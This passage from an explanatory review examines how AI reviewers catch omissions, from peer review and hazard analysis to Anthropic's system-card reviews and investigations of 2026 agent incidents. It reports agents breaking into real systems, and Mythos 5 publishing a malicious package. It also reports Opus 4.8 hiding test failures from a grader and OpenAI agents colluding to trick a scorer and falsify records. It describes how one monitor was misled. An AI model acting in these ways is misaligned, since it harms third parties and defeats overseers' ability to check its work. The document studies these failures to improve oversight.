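When the models had one right and one wrong argument to choose from, they did about as well as chance. When both arguments were wrong, they almost never found the right answer, although it was usually one of the options in the question. Gemma did worse at each level.

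Wen and colleagues suggest that people benefit because they are better at comparing two things than at judging one alone, and because each level of critique gives the next reader a structure to work from. They recommend training models to identify critical errors and keeping their critiques diverse, because if all the models make the same argument, the higher levels have nothing to correct.

### What each side overlooks

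Scientific peer review comes closer to the open-ended search for omissions, because reviewers have no list of options to choose from. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, had eight models review about 680 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. They compared these with the conference's human-written meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the most important points, and filled in details from the individual reviews. A model then labelled each strength and weakness by its subject, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality it concerned, such as validity, clarity or novelty.

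Agreement between the models and the experts was low. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 of 0.37, even though two points counted as a match if they had the same labels, whatever their content. The models and experts did agree well that experiments had weaknesses, with an F1 above 0.8 for the three models that Shin and colleagues examined most closely. The models concentrated heavily on technical validity. They often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, whereas the experts did so far more often. The models also paid less attention than the experts to whether a paper dealt properly with earlier research.

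A reader can often find an invalid experiment by studying the paper. Lack of novelty is harder to see because it depends on work outside the paper, and weak papers are usually written as if their ideas were new. Similarly, a safety plan may describe its precautions clearly but leave out one that similar companies learned to take after an accident.

The models also made about the same number of points on every paper, while the experts' number varied. On average, the models made 7.9 points per paper and the experts 5.4. Shin and colleagues did not check whether any point was correct, so a valid criticism that the experts had overlooked counted against the model. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind current ones.

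Newer models still overlook different things from people. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed research on microbes that may cause cancer. A human reviewer found four errors in how papers presented their results. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught any of these, and both caught the same miscalculated percentage. GPT-5 also found three errors that the human had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro found two and GPT-5 Nano found one. These numbers are small, but the human and the models found mostly different errors, so using both would have caught more than using either alone.

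The pattern was different when reviewers had to describe a study's limitations. The experts tended to name different limitations, while the models named similar ones. Each model also tended to combine points from several experts. One model may therefore cover as many points as a few experts, but a second model will probably add less than a second expert would. Goel and colleagues' finding that models increasingly resemble each other is consistent with this.

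### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards that nobody has listed yet. One of the most widely used is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, which looks at how a system is controlled. In outline:

1. The analysts state which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or machines, and list the actions each can take.
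3. For each action, they ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it in the wrong circumstances, to take it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action and write a rule to prevent it.

In the server plan, the staff member who approves deletions is one controller. In step 3, the analysts ask what happens if the approval doesn't come or comes too late, and if they answer seriously, they will soon consider the night shift. The method still depends on the drawing from step 2, because the analysts will not ask about a person or action missing from it.

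These standard questions convert easily into prompts, which is one reason *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) used STPA for an early trial on a simple water heater. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts on two more realistic systems, a car's automatic emergency brake and a scheme for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without people, but it could outperform the experts when the division of work was carefully designed. Prompts written specifically for STPA made its results more relevant. However, its analyses tended to be more conservative and less comprehensive.

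A full comparison would list the hazards only the engineers identified, the hazards only the model identified, and the model's false alarms. Qi and colleagues' main findings are about overall quality, so evidence on these lists has to come from other studies. That evidence is stronger on what models miss than on what they add.

*SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis in vehicles, gives the clearest account of what models leave out. Models often identified the main malfunction but omitted the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the position of other traffic. These circumstances affect how likely a collision is and how a driver can respond, so an accurate description that omits them can still misrepresent the risk.

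The models also misjudged how well a driver could avoid the accident. In this method, a fixed rule sets the safety class from ratings of how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be, and how controllable the event is. A single wrong rating can change how strict the safety requirements are. The two errors may be connected, since it is hard to judge whether a driver can stop in time without considering that the road is wet.

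The best evidence on what models can add concerns *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a claim in a safety argument. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough charge to complete its mission. One defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. The study found language models promising for both identifying known defeaters and generating new ones.

Even specialists find it difficult to decide which new defeaters are false alarms. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed model-generated defeaters by hand and apparently agreed only weakly about their quality. If experts disagree this much, a measured false-alarm rate depends heavily on which expert judges the defeaters.

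People and models can also both miss hazards because of how they define the system. An analyst who uses an AI tool to study a brake will normally include the brake, the car and the driver in the system but leave out the tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it found, which more reviews of the brake would not have revealed, include an unlogged model call, a report sent with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

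Another established method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), starts with assembling a team. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes it, the members need to know the system's operation, maintenance and engineering design in depth. A model can follow the method's steps, but it has that knowledge only if somebody supplies it.

### Repairing failures that people have chosen

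In the August 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers, AI did better than people on a task with a very different structure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and the leaking of private information. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model, and received a score after each attempt. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

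```
share closed = (score after training − score before)
               ÷ (perfect score − score before)
```

The agents reduced all ten failures without significantly harming the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. On three of the seven, however, every human idea either scored zero or was disqualified for damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

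The people also could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates that figure. Chen and colleagues write, "we do not treat this as a direct comparison". They consider the result evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

Thirty new runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Expert guidance on where to begin therefore did not help the agents.

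Before each training run in the experiment, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out a detail needed to reproduce the work.

Chen and colleagues supplied the failures, all of them already well known, so the experiment tests whether agents can repair problems, not whether they can discover them. Agents given several tests of the same failure found methods that carried over to new situations, but when they were given only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

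## AI review of a developer's own safety assessments

Omissions in a system card matter because customers, researchers and governments rely on it to learn what a developer knows about a new model. For at least two releases in 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model review the card's alignment section before publication. This section covers whether the new model deceives users, gets around restrictions or pursues goals of its own. Anthropic included the review in both cards under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment".

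The reviewer each time was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced on April 7 without making it generally available. This is closer to cross-model review than to strict self-review, because staff wrote the assessment and it concerned a different model, although the same developer made both models.

### The Opus 4.7 review

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Staff had given Mythos Preview the draft safety assessment and access to relevant discussions on Slack, the company's internal chat system. They asked it to compare the two and decide whether the draft was a broadly accurate summary of their investigations, and in particular whether it misrepresented anything material or left out important concerns. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary published on the day of the release, quotes the prompt and much of the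 answer.

Mythos Preview called the section "a fair summary" and found that the draft disclosed the three issues staff had focused on most. The first was that Opus 4.7 had higher *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The second was that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, and the increase was larger than in recent earlier models. The third was that Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessors on some categories of misuse.

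The review also found that some of the summary bullets at the top of the section were milder than the detailed subsections or the language researchers had used while working. The published card has a similar discrepancy between its executive summary and its account of the suppression experiment. Both describe the effect as modest, but only the detailed account calls the results "moderately concerning" and explains that some of the model's honesty may depend on circumstances that resemble a test. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it invented data, claimed to be human, and planted fake security flaws in code after failing to find real ones.

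Mythos Preview also wrote that staff had produced the assessment "under real time pressure" and would have liked longer to explain the evaluation-awareness results. They also had less evidence from internal use of the model than for some earlier releases. Mythos Preview advised readers to weigh the conclusions accordingly. Anthropic broadly agreed with the review, according to allthings.how, and released the model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the model overall as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior".

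### The Opus 4.8 review

Anthropic repeated the exercise for the Opus 4.8 card of May 28, 2026, and called it "an experimental source of additional assurance". Mythos Preview could read many internal Slack channels, where the vast majority of discussion about the assessment took place. It could also direct *subagents*, other AI agents that investigate particular points for it.

At first, with no special instruction, Mythos Preview found information on Slack about its own review of Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar one instead of starting afresh. Staff then asked it not to read or anchor on discussion of earlier reviews, and listed places where it might find such discussion. If Anthropic hadn't noticed the similarity, readers might reasonably have taken the second review as confirmation of the first. The later reviewers in Song's pilot had copied earlier verdicts in much the same way.

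| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A fair summary | Broadly accurate and candid; no false statements found, and no evidence of bad-faith omission |
| Main concerns that the draft disclosed | Evaluation awareness; more deception when researchers suppressed it; worse results on some misuse | Speculation about graders; internal signs of unstated grader awareness; possible distortion of results by evaluation awareness |
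| Criticisms | Milder summary bullets; time pressure; open questions; thin evidence from internal use | No specific test for training-gaming; early stopping not connected to the internal evidence about it; one claim to confirm on the released version |
| Anthropic's response | Broadly agreed | Broadly reasonable; better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable |

Most of the criticism for Opus 4.7 was about tone and working conditions, while the criticism for Opus 4.8 was about particular claims and so was easier for Anthropic to act on.

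The most substantial criticism concerned *graders*, the programs or models that score a model's output in training and testing. During training, Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about how a grader would assess its work. Anthropic was concerned that the model might be prioritising the appearance of success over actual success, but concluded that its outward behaviour had not become worse. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tests for training-gaming (roughly, doing whatever earns a good score). This gap is more serious than a missing caveat because without a test, nobody has the evidence.

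Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements. But the key findings, listed just before the review, still include the statement that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", with no mention of the missing test. Readers learn about it only in the review.

Mythos Preview also criticized the draft's treatment of Opus 4.8's habit of stopping early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Staff had discussed the pattern a good deal, and there was reportedly evidence from the model's internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview recommended connecting that evidence to the complaints from people who had tried the model. The published card lists early stopping among those complaints but doesn't connect it to the evidence. Mythos Preview also recommended confirming that a claim about late training held for the version Anthropic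 was about to release. Anthropic's printed reply doesn't mention either recommendation.

Evidence from internal use was still thin in May, a limitation Mythos Preview had raised in April. This time, Anthropic disclosed it in the body of the section. The worst behaviour its monitoring found in Opus 4.8 was less concerning than the worst in Mythos Preview, but Anthropic noted that staff had also used Opus 4.8 less before release.

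### What the comparison can find

thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, draws attention to the wording of the prompt. Anthropic asked whether the section accurately summarised its internal investigations. It did not ask whether Mythos Preview thought the section was right about Opus 4.7, and thezvi doubts that the model had full permission to say what it really thought.

The equivalent for the server plan would be to compare it with the minutes of the meetings about it. The reviewer could find that the plan left out the night shift if an engineer had mentioned it in a meeting, but if nobody had, the plan would match the minutes and pass.

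The check is still worth having, because a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to leave out awkward findings, and an outsider who sees only the published card can't detect that. A reviewer with access to the discussions can compare the draft with them. But the reviewers in Fox and colleagues' study could compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations, and they still missed most omissions. A few months of Slack messages are much longer and messier than a consultation transcript. Mythos Preview is probably far better at such comparisons than those reviewers, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many omissions it would catch.

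It is unclear whether either review contained a concern that staff had not already raised. The early stopping was "internally-prominent", and staff had identified the open questions about Opus 4.7 themselves. The missing test for training-gaming is the best candidate for an original finding, but Mythos Preview could equally have read about it on Slack. Anthropic could settle this by stating whether each criticism came from staff discussions or from the reviewer.

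Anthropic also asked for the published review to be a short summary that omitted competitively sensitive information, details that might help people misuse the model, and claims it had not substantiated well enough to stand behind. The last restriction is sensible for a public document, but the first sign of a new hazard is often a claim that nobody has substantiated yet. If one researcher had an unconfirmed suspicion about Opus 4.8, the reviewer could find it and leave it out under this restriction, and the public could not tell from the review that the suspicion existed.

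The review also could not detect concerns that staff never wrote down. Mythos Preview reviewed only the alignment section, which excludes most of the card, including Anthropic's overall judgement of alignment risk. For Opus 4.8, that judgement rests partly on a comparison with Mythos Preview, whose risks Anthropic had already assessed. In July, Anthropic likewise compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, an earlier model it had rated as very low risk. If Anthropic missed a hazard in the earlier assessment, it can easily miss the same hazard in the later one, and comparing the new draft with new discussions is unlikely to reveal it.

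Even simple inconsistencies can fall outside the scope of such a review. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because the executive summary described alignment risk as "low" and a later section as "very low". A reviewer that saw only the alignment section could not have caught the contradiction.

### The same-family objection

Claude models also helped produce the evidence for these assessments. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise training transcripts so staff could look for worrying behaviour. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards conducted and scored about 2,600 simulated sessions. So the model that reviewed the alignment section had also helped generate some of the results in it.

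Critics object that agreement among these models may reflect shared assumptions. Suppose that Claude models generally regard deleting old files as helpful tidying. The model under test deletes some files, and the model that scores the session doesn't mark this as a fault, so the staff who read the scores don't discuss it. The reviewer then finds that the draft matches the staff's discussions and calls it a fair summary, which adds to the agreement but provides no evidence about the deletions.

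People can break this chain by using the model themselves. Complaints from the trial use of Opus 4.8 included file deletions that were only debatably necessary. Anthropic also reports that experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and that the whole investigation took more than a hundred hours of their time. The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests. The objection therefore applies to much of the evidence, but not all of it.

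The concern about shared assumptions applies more strongly to scoring behaviour than to comparing a draft with staff discussions. To score a session, a model has to decide what counts as a fault, and a shared assumption could affect that decision. In the comparison, the reviewer can read the researchers' own words, so it can notice that they were worried even if it doesn't share the worry. It still has to judge which worries are important enough to mention. Mythos Preview's low score for favouring transcripts labelled as Claude's makes simple favouritism towards related models unlikely, but that test did not measure shared assumptions.

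The choice of reviewer is also somewhat circular. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "according to our evaluations", and Claude models carry out part of those evaluations. thezvi summarises examples from the Opus 4.7 card of Mythos Preview failing in ordinary work. The model labelled claims as verified without verifying them, and wrote an elaborate report after a tool had returned nothing. Such lapses may be rare, but they are a reason to ask which statements the model checked, and how, when it reports finding "no false statements" in a long technical section.

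A model from another developer would be less likely to share Claude's assumptions, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it would share some. It would also have to read Anthropic's private messages, which is presumably a large part of why Anthropic used its own model. Anthropic could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without sending anything to a competitor. That model would probably be a weaker reviewer, but because it comes from another family, it might still catch something new.

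Reviewers from the same family can catch one another's misconduct. In a case Anthropic describes, a model grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because tests were failing. The grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, so Opus 4.8 decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the episode. The grader's narrow view of the transcript could have misled a model from any developer.

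More recent assessments also rely heavily on AI reviewers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic had another AI model check about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying to the user and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Using a fixed list makes the scores comparable between models, but they might not reflect misleading behaviour that isn't on the list.

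### What publication adds

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defends the practice as a way to support claims that depend on private information. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he argues that outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's judgement on a messy question when the developer is under pressure to reach a particular answer. They can more easily believe that the developer didn't lie about a model's answer. By publishing the prompt and the answer, the developer makes a narrower claim, and it would be embarrassing to be caught lying about it.

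The argument works only if the model would have answered differently about a misleading draft. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested testing this by giving Mythos Preview altered summaries that were unreasonable to various degrees. Anthropic could delete the suppression experiment from one copy, replace "moderately concerning" with "reassuring" in another, and add a false claim to a third. If the model called all of them fair, its approval of the real draft would mean very little. Having it also review the unaltered draft several times would show how often it raises false alarms. Like any test with planted faults, this one would measure only how well the model detects concealment of concerns that staff already know about.

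Outsiders can't run the test themselves because they don't have the draft or the Slack messages. They can compare the review with the rest of the card and see that the key findings don't mention that a test for training-gaming was missing. They can also compare the card with what happens after release, including incidents that pre-release testing did not foresee. A mismatch would show that the assessment was incomplete, but the review might still have been accurate if staff had not anticipated the problem either.

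A developer could also repeat the review until it got a favourable answer. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. There was evidently at least one other run, because Anthropic found out what happened without the instruction about earlier reviews, and it explained why it changed the procedure. It could address this concern with little effort by stating how many runs there were and publishing them all.

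thezvi proposes going further and letting selected outsiders hold a full conversation with Mythos Preview while it has internal access, with monitoring to prevent leaks. They could ask what worries it about the new model, which is a more open question than the one in Anthropic's prompt. They could also press it on vague answers and have it carry out its own investigation. They would need to see any standing instructions that the model was working under. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often goes along with instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

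Anthropic has also published reviews by people. Its pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) includes reviews it sought from its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic finalised the report about two months after the cutoff for evidence. Its policy did not yet depend on the report, so the reviewers weren't holding up a release.

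## What AI reviewers missed in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Investigators had far more text than people could read, so they had AI models read most of it. Two of the resulting reports are unusually open about what those models got wrong. Both rely mainly on *transcripts*, records of an agent's written reasoning, its actions and the results.

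### The transcripts outside the first search

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. Each happened during an exercise in which the model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

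Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. They found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that also involved internet access and that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine.

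The search apparently went wrong in choosing which transcripts to examine. Like most of the known flaws in the Pillow experiment, the January incident never reached a reviewer that could have judged it, and rereading the same 141,000 transcripts would not have helped. It came to light because staff had to compile records for someone else.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe.

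The number of transcripts is a good argument for using AI reviewers. At one minute per transcript, a person working full-time would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million. Claude also recognised the January incident once it was among the transcripts to be read, so the earlier failure doesn't suggest that the model is unable to recognise such incidents.

Finding all four incidents again is weaker evidence that no others remain. Staff already knew about them, so the scan resembled a test with planted faults. A scan that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, even if each were an independent test, and these were less independent because the same outside partner had built all four exercises. The first scan also set aside 98% of the transcripts before Claude saw them. If an agent had done serious damage without leaving any sign of internet access, for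 example inside Anthropic's own network, Claude would probably never have seen the transcript.

An internal search can also miss events at another organisation. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's own testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs.

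### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of its four. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of these machines belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. Even so, one of them leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database.

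In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied solely on the models' statements. The investigators had the same transcripts as before, but this time they tested the models' explanations.

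In one test, the investigators took the output that Mythos 5 had received after each action and showed it, without the preceding context, to separate instances of the model. They asked these instances whether each output was evidence of a real or a simulated system, then compared the answers with what the acting model had written about the same evidence during the incident. They ran a similar test on another incident, involving an internal research model of roughly equal ability, but looked only at the period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

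| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances judged the evidence real | 79% | 66% |
| Acting model treated it as real | 1% | 31% |
| Acting model found it ambiguous | Not reported separately | 24% |
| Acting model treated it as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Acting model took no position | 27% | 7% |

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but it clearly did so only three times during the incident. (Three of the run's 1,881 actions would be 0.2%, so the 1% figure is presumably based on fewer actions.) Once, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "not okay", but then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

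The gap between 79% and 1% does not isolate the effect of context, because the investigators put the question only to the separate instances, while the acting model was working on another task. The lack of a direct question might explain much of the 27% on which Mythos 5 took no position. It explains the 72% less convincingly, because there the model took a position by treating the evidence as simulated.

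The two percentages were also measured differently, since one summarises answers to a question and the other depends on interpreting free-form reasoning. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify such reasoning and could not check every classification by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

The internal research model is a fairer comparison because it was considering the question, running tests and writing about the problem for roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its gap was still 35 percentage points, compared with 78 for Mythos 5. The models and incidents differ, so the difference between the gaps does not isolate the effect of being asked. But the smaller gap suggests that the Mythos 5 gap was partly due to the model not being asked, and that context still has a substantial effect.

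Another experiment varied only the context. The investigators paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model each time whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this peaked at about 88% shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. It had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

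Acknowledgement partly recovered near action 1,690, when a *compaction* shortened the conversation so that the model could continue. It jumped to about 40% and then settled at around 30%. An earlier compaction had been followed by a fall, so shortening the context does not reliably help.

These results support fresh-session review more strongly than Song's experiments with short programs and documents did, because Mythos 5 had spent hours pursuing a goal and had interpreted a long series of observations in a way that let it continue. But a developer who wanted to use separate instances as an alarm would also need to know how often they mistake simulated output for real output.

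### Questions that helped and questions that did not

Further questioning often made Mythos 5's answers worse. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and insisted that there was no risk. It stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

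This is a problem for higher-order critique by the same model, because asking it to justify a mistaken first answer can produce a better defence of the mistake. The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its answers were private notes, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect.

The internal research model responded better. When the investigators suggested that it had treated the evidence unevenly, it at least partly agreed every time. In 28% of its answers, it also changed its conclusion and answered that the internet was real.

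The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card Mythos Preview had called a fair summary, is closer to an error of omission. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website from the practice network and the name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. When investigators replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs.

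Asking directly about permission did not solve this. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When the investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. But the second question almost gives away the answer, and the investigators found that wording influenced the models' responses in general. The early version of Opus 4.6 always replied that the exercise authorised it, even when asked where its authority came from.

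A reviewer has to suspect that permission is missing before it can ask the more useful question.

Recognising a problem also did not reliably change what the models did. In one replay, when Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that the internet was real, the share of its responses that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still carried on at about the same rate, roughly 45%. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached a live system on the public internet.

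Reminders soon lost much of their effect. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder to use only the systems named in its task. With three of its own turns between the reminder and the decision, it stopped in 40%, so Herd's proposed review before each action would probably have to block the action or repeat the warning.

### A monitor that accepted the explanation

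Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One new kind of monitor, which checks an agent's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. In that case, the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and conclude that nobody was being harmed.

The monitor made the same mistake as the agent because it relied on the agent's account, a risk that Herd had already described for reviewers of plans. A monitor can look at only the actions and their results, but it then misses reasoning that sometimes reveals bad intentions. Running both kinds of monitor would avoid having to choose between them.

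Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the security filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. These tests used incidents Anthropic already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how the same tools would handle an unfamiliar one.

Some outside evidence shows the same pattern. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 frequently treating real targets as simulated in its reasoning. In the incident Kumari describes, the model kept trying even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. So supplying a missing fact may not be enough, even when the fact is clear.

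Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed such severe behaviour. The company had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards, but it had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

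METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. Two other METR publications on Anthropic cover different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's report. A November report is about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

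### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in outsiders earlier. In July, it had tens of thousands of agents attempt ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit known software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

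METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. The agents used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, provided by OpenAI, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so they had to rely heavily on the agents' analysis.

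### Mistakes by the AI analysts

One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An analyst that searched for anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because the other agents had approved the change.

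Neither analyst appeared to be lying. The first left out the most important point about the episode, and a review by the same model reached a less sound judgement, because both analysts gave too much weight to the attackers' approval of one another.

The investigators also ran twelve *sweeps*, in which GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts for one particular kind of behaviour. The results illustrate several different weaknesses:

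| Subject of the sweep | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that considered alerting a person | 10 reports, of which 3 to 6 were real | False alarms |
| Agents that falsified records of their actions | At least 96 transcripts | Missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board |
| Agents interested in tampering with their records | At least 20% of agents | Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50% |
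| Large joint projects and team structures | Separate analyses of each | Investigators lacked time to read and use much of the results |

The last row shows how a problem can go unnoticed even after a model has found it. Anything important that an analyst described on a page nobody read had no effect on the investigation's conclusions. More AI review would have lengthened the reports without giving the three investigators more time to read them.

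The analysts did much better on tasks with checkable answers. For example, METR sampled 100 messages from the board and asked an analyst to trace each one to its author. With the fullest set of transcripts, the analyst identified the likely author of 99 messages and the exact action that produced 93. The investigators, with help from the analysts, also built a method for estimating when each action happened. In about 139,000 tests against known times, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although a few in thinly documented periods were off by much more.

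Most of the important questions had no such check. To decide whether an episode was deceptive, or whether agents had coordinated effectively, an analyst had to understand a long history and judge what mattered. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Better prompts helped somewhat.

The investigators also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately deceived them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the attacking agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet the sweep found none that tried to tell a person. The analysts, by contrast, had been instructed to report such behaviour. The investigators noticed no specific lies, but they were not confident that they would have detected one.

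### What the last visit added

The investigators' understanding changed a good deal over the three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | A partial account, with no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The main types of message and more about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
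| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | How the large joint projects developed, that agents had falsified some records, and several missing steps in the sequence of events |

Most of the new understanding of the joint projects came from fuller data. To follow a project, the investigators had to know who had written and read each message, but the earlier transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the last visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, referred to an agent. They had previously thought it was a stage of a project.

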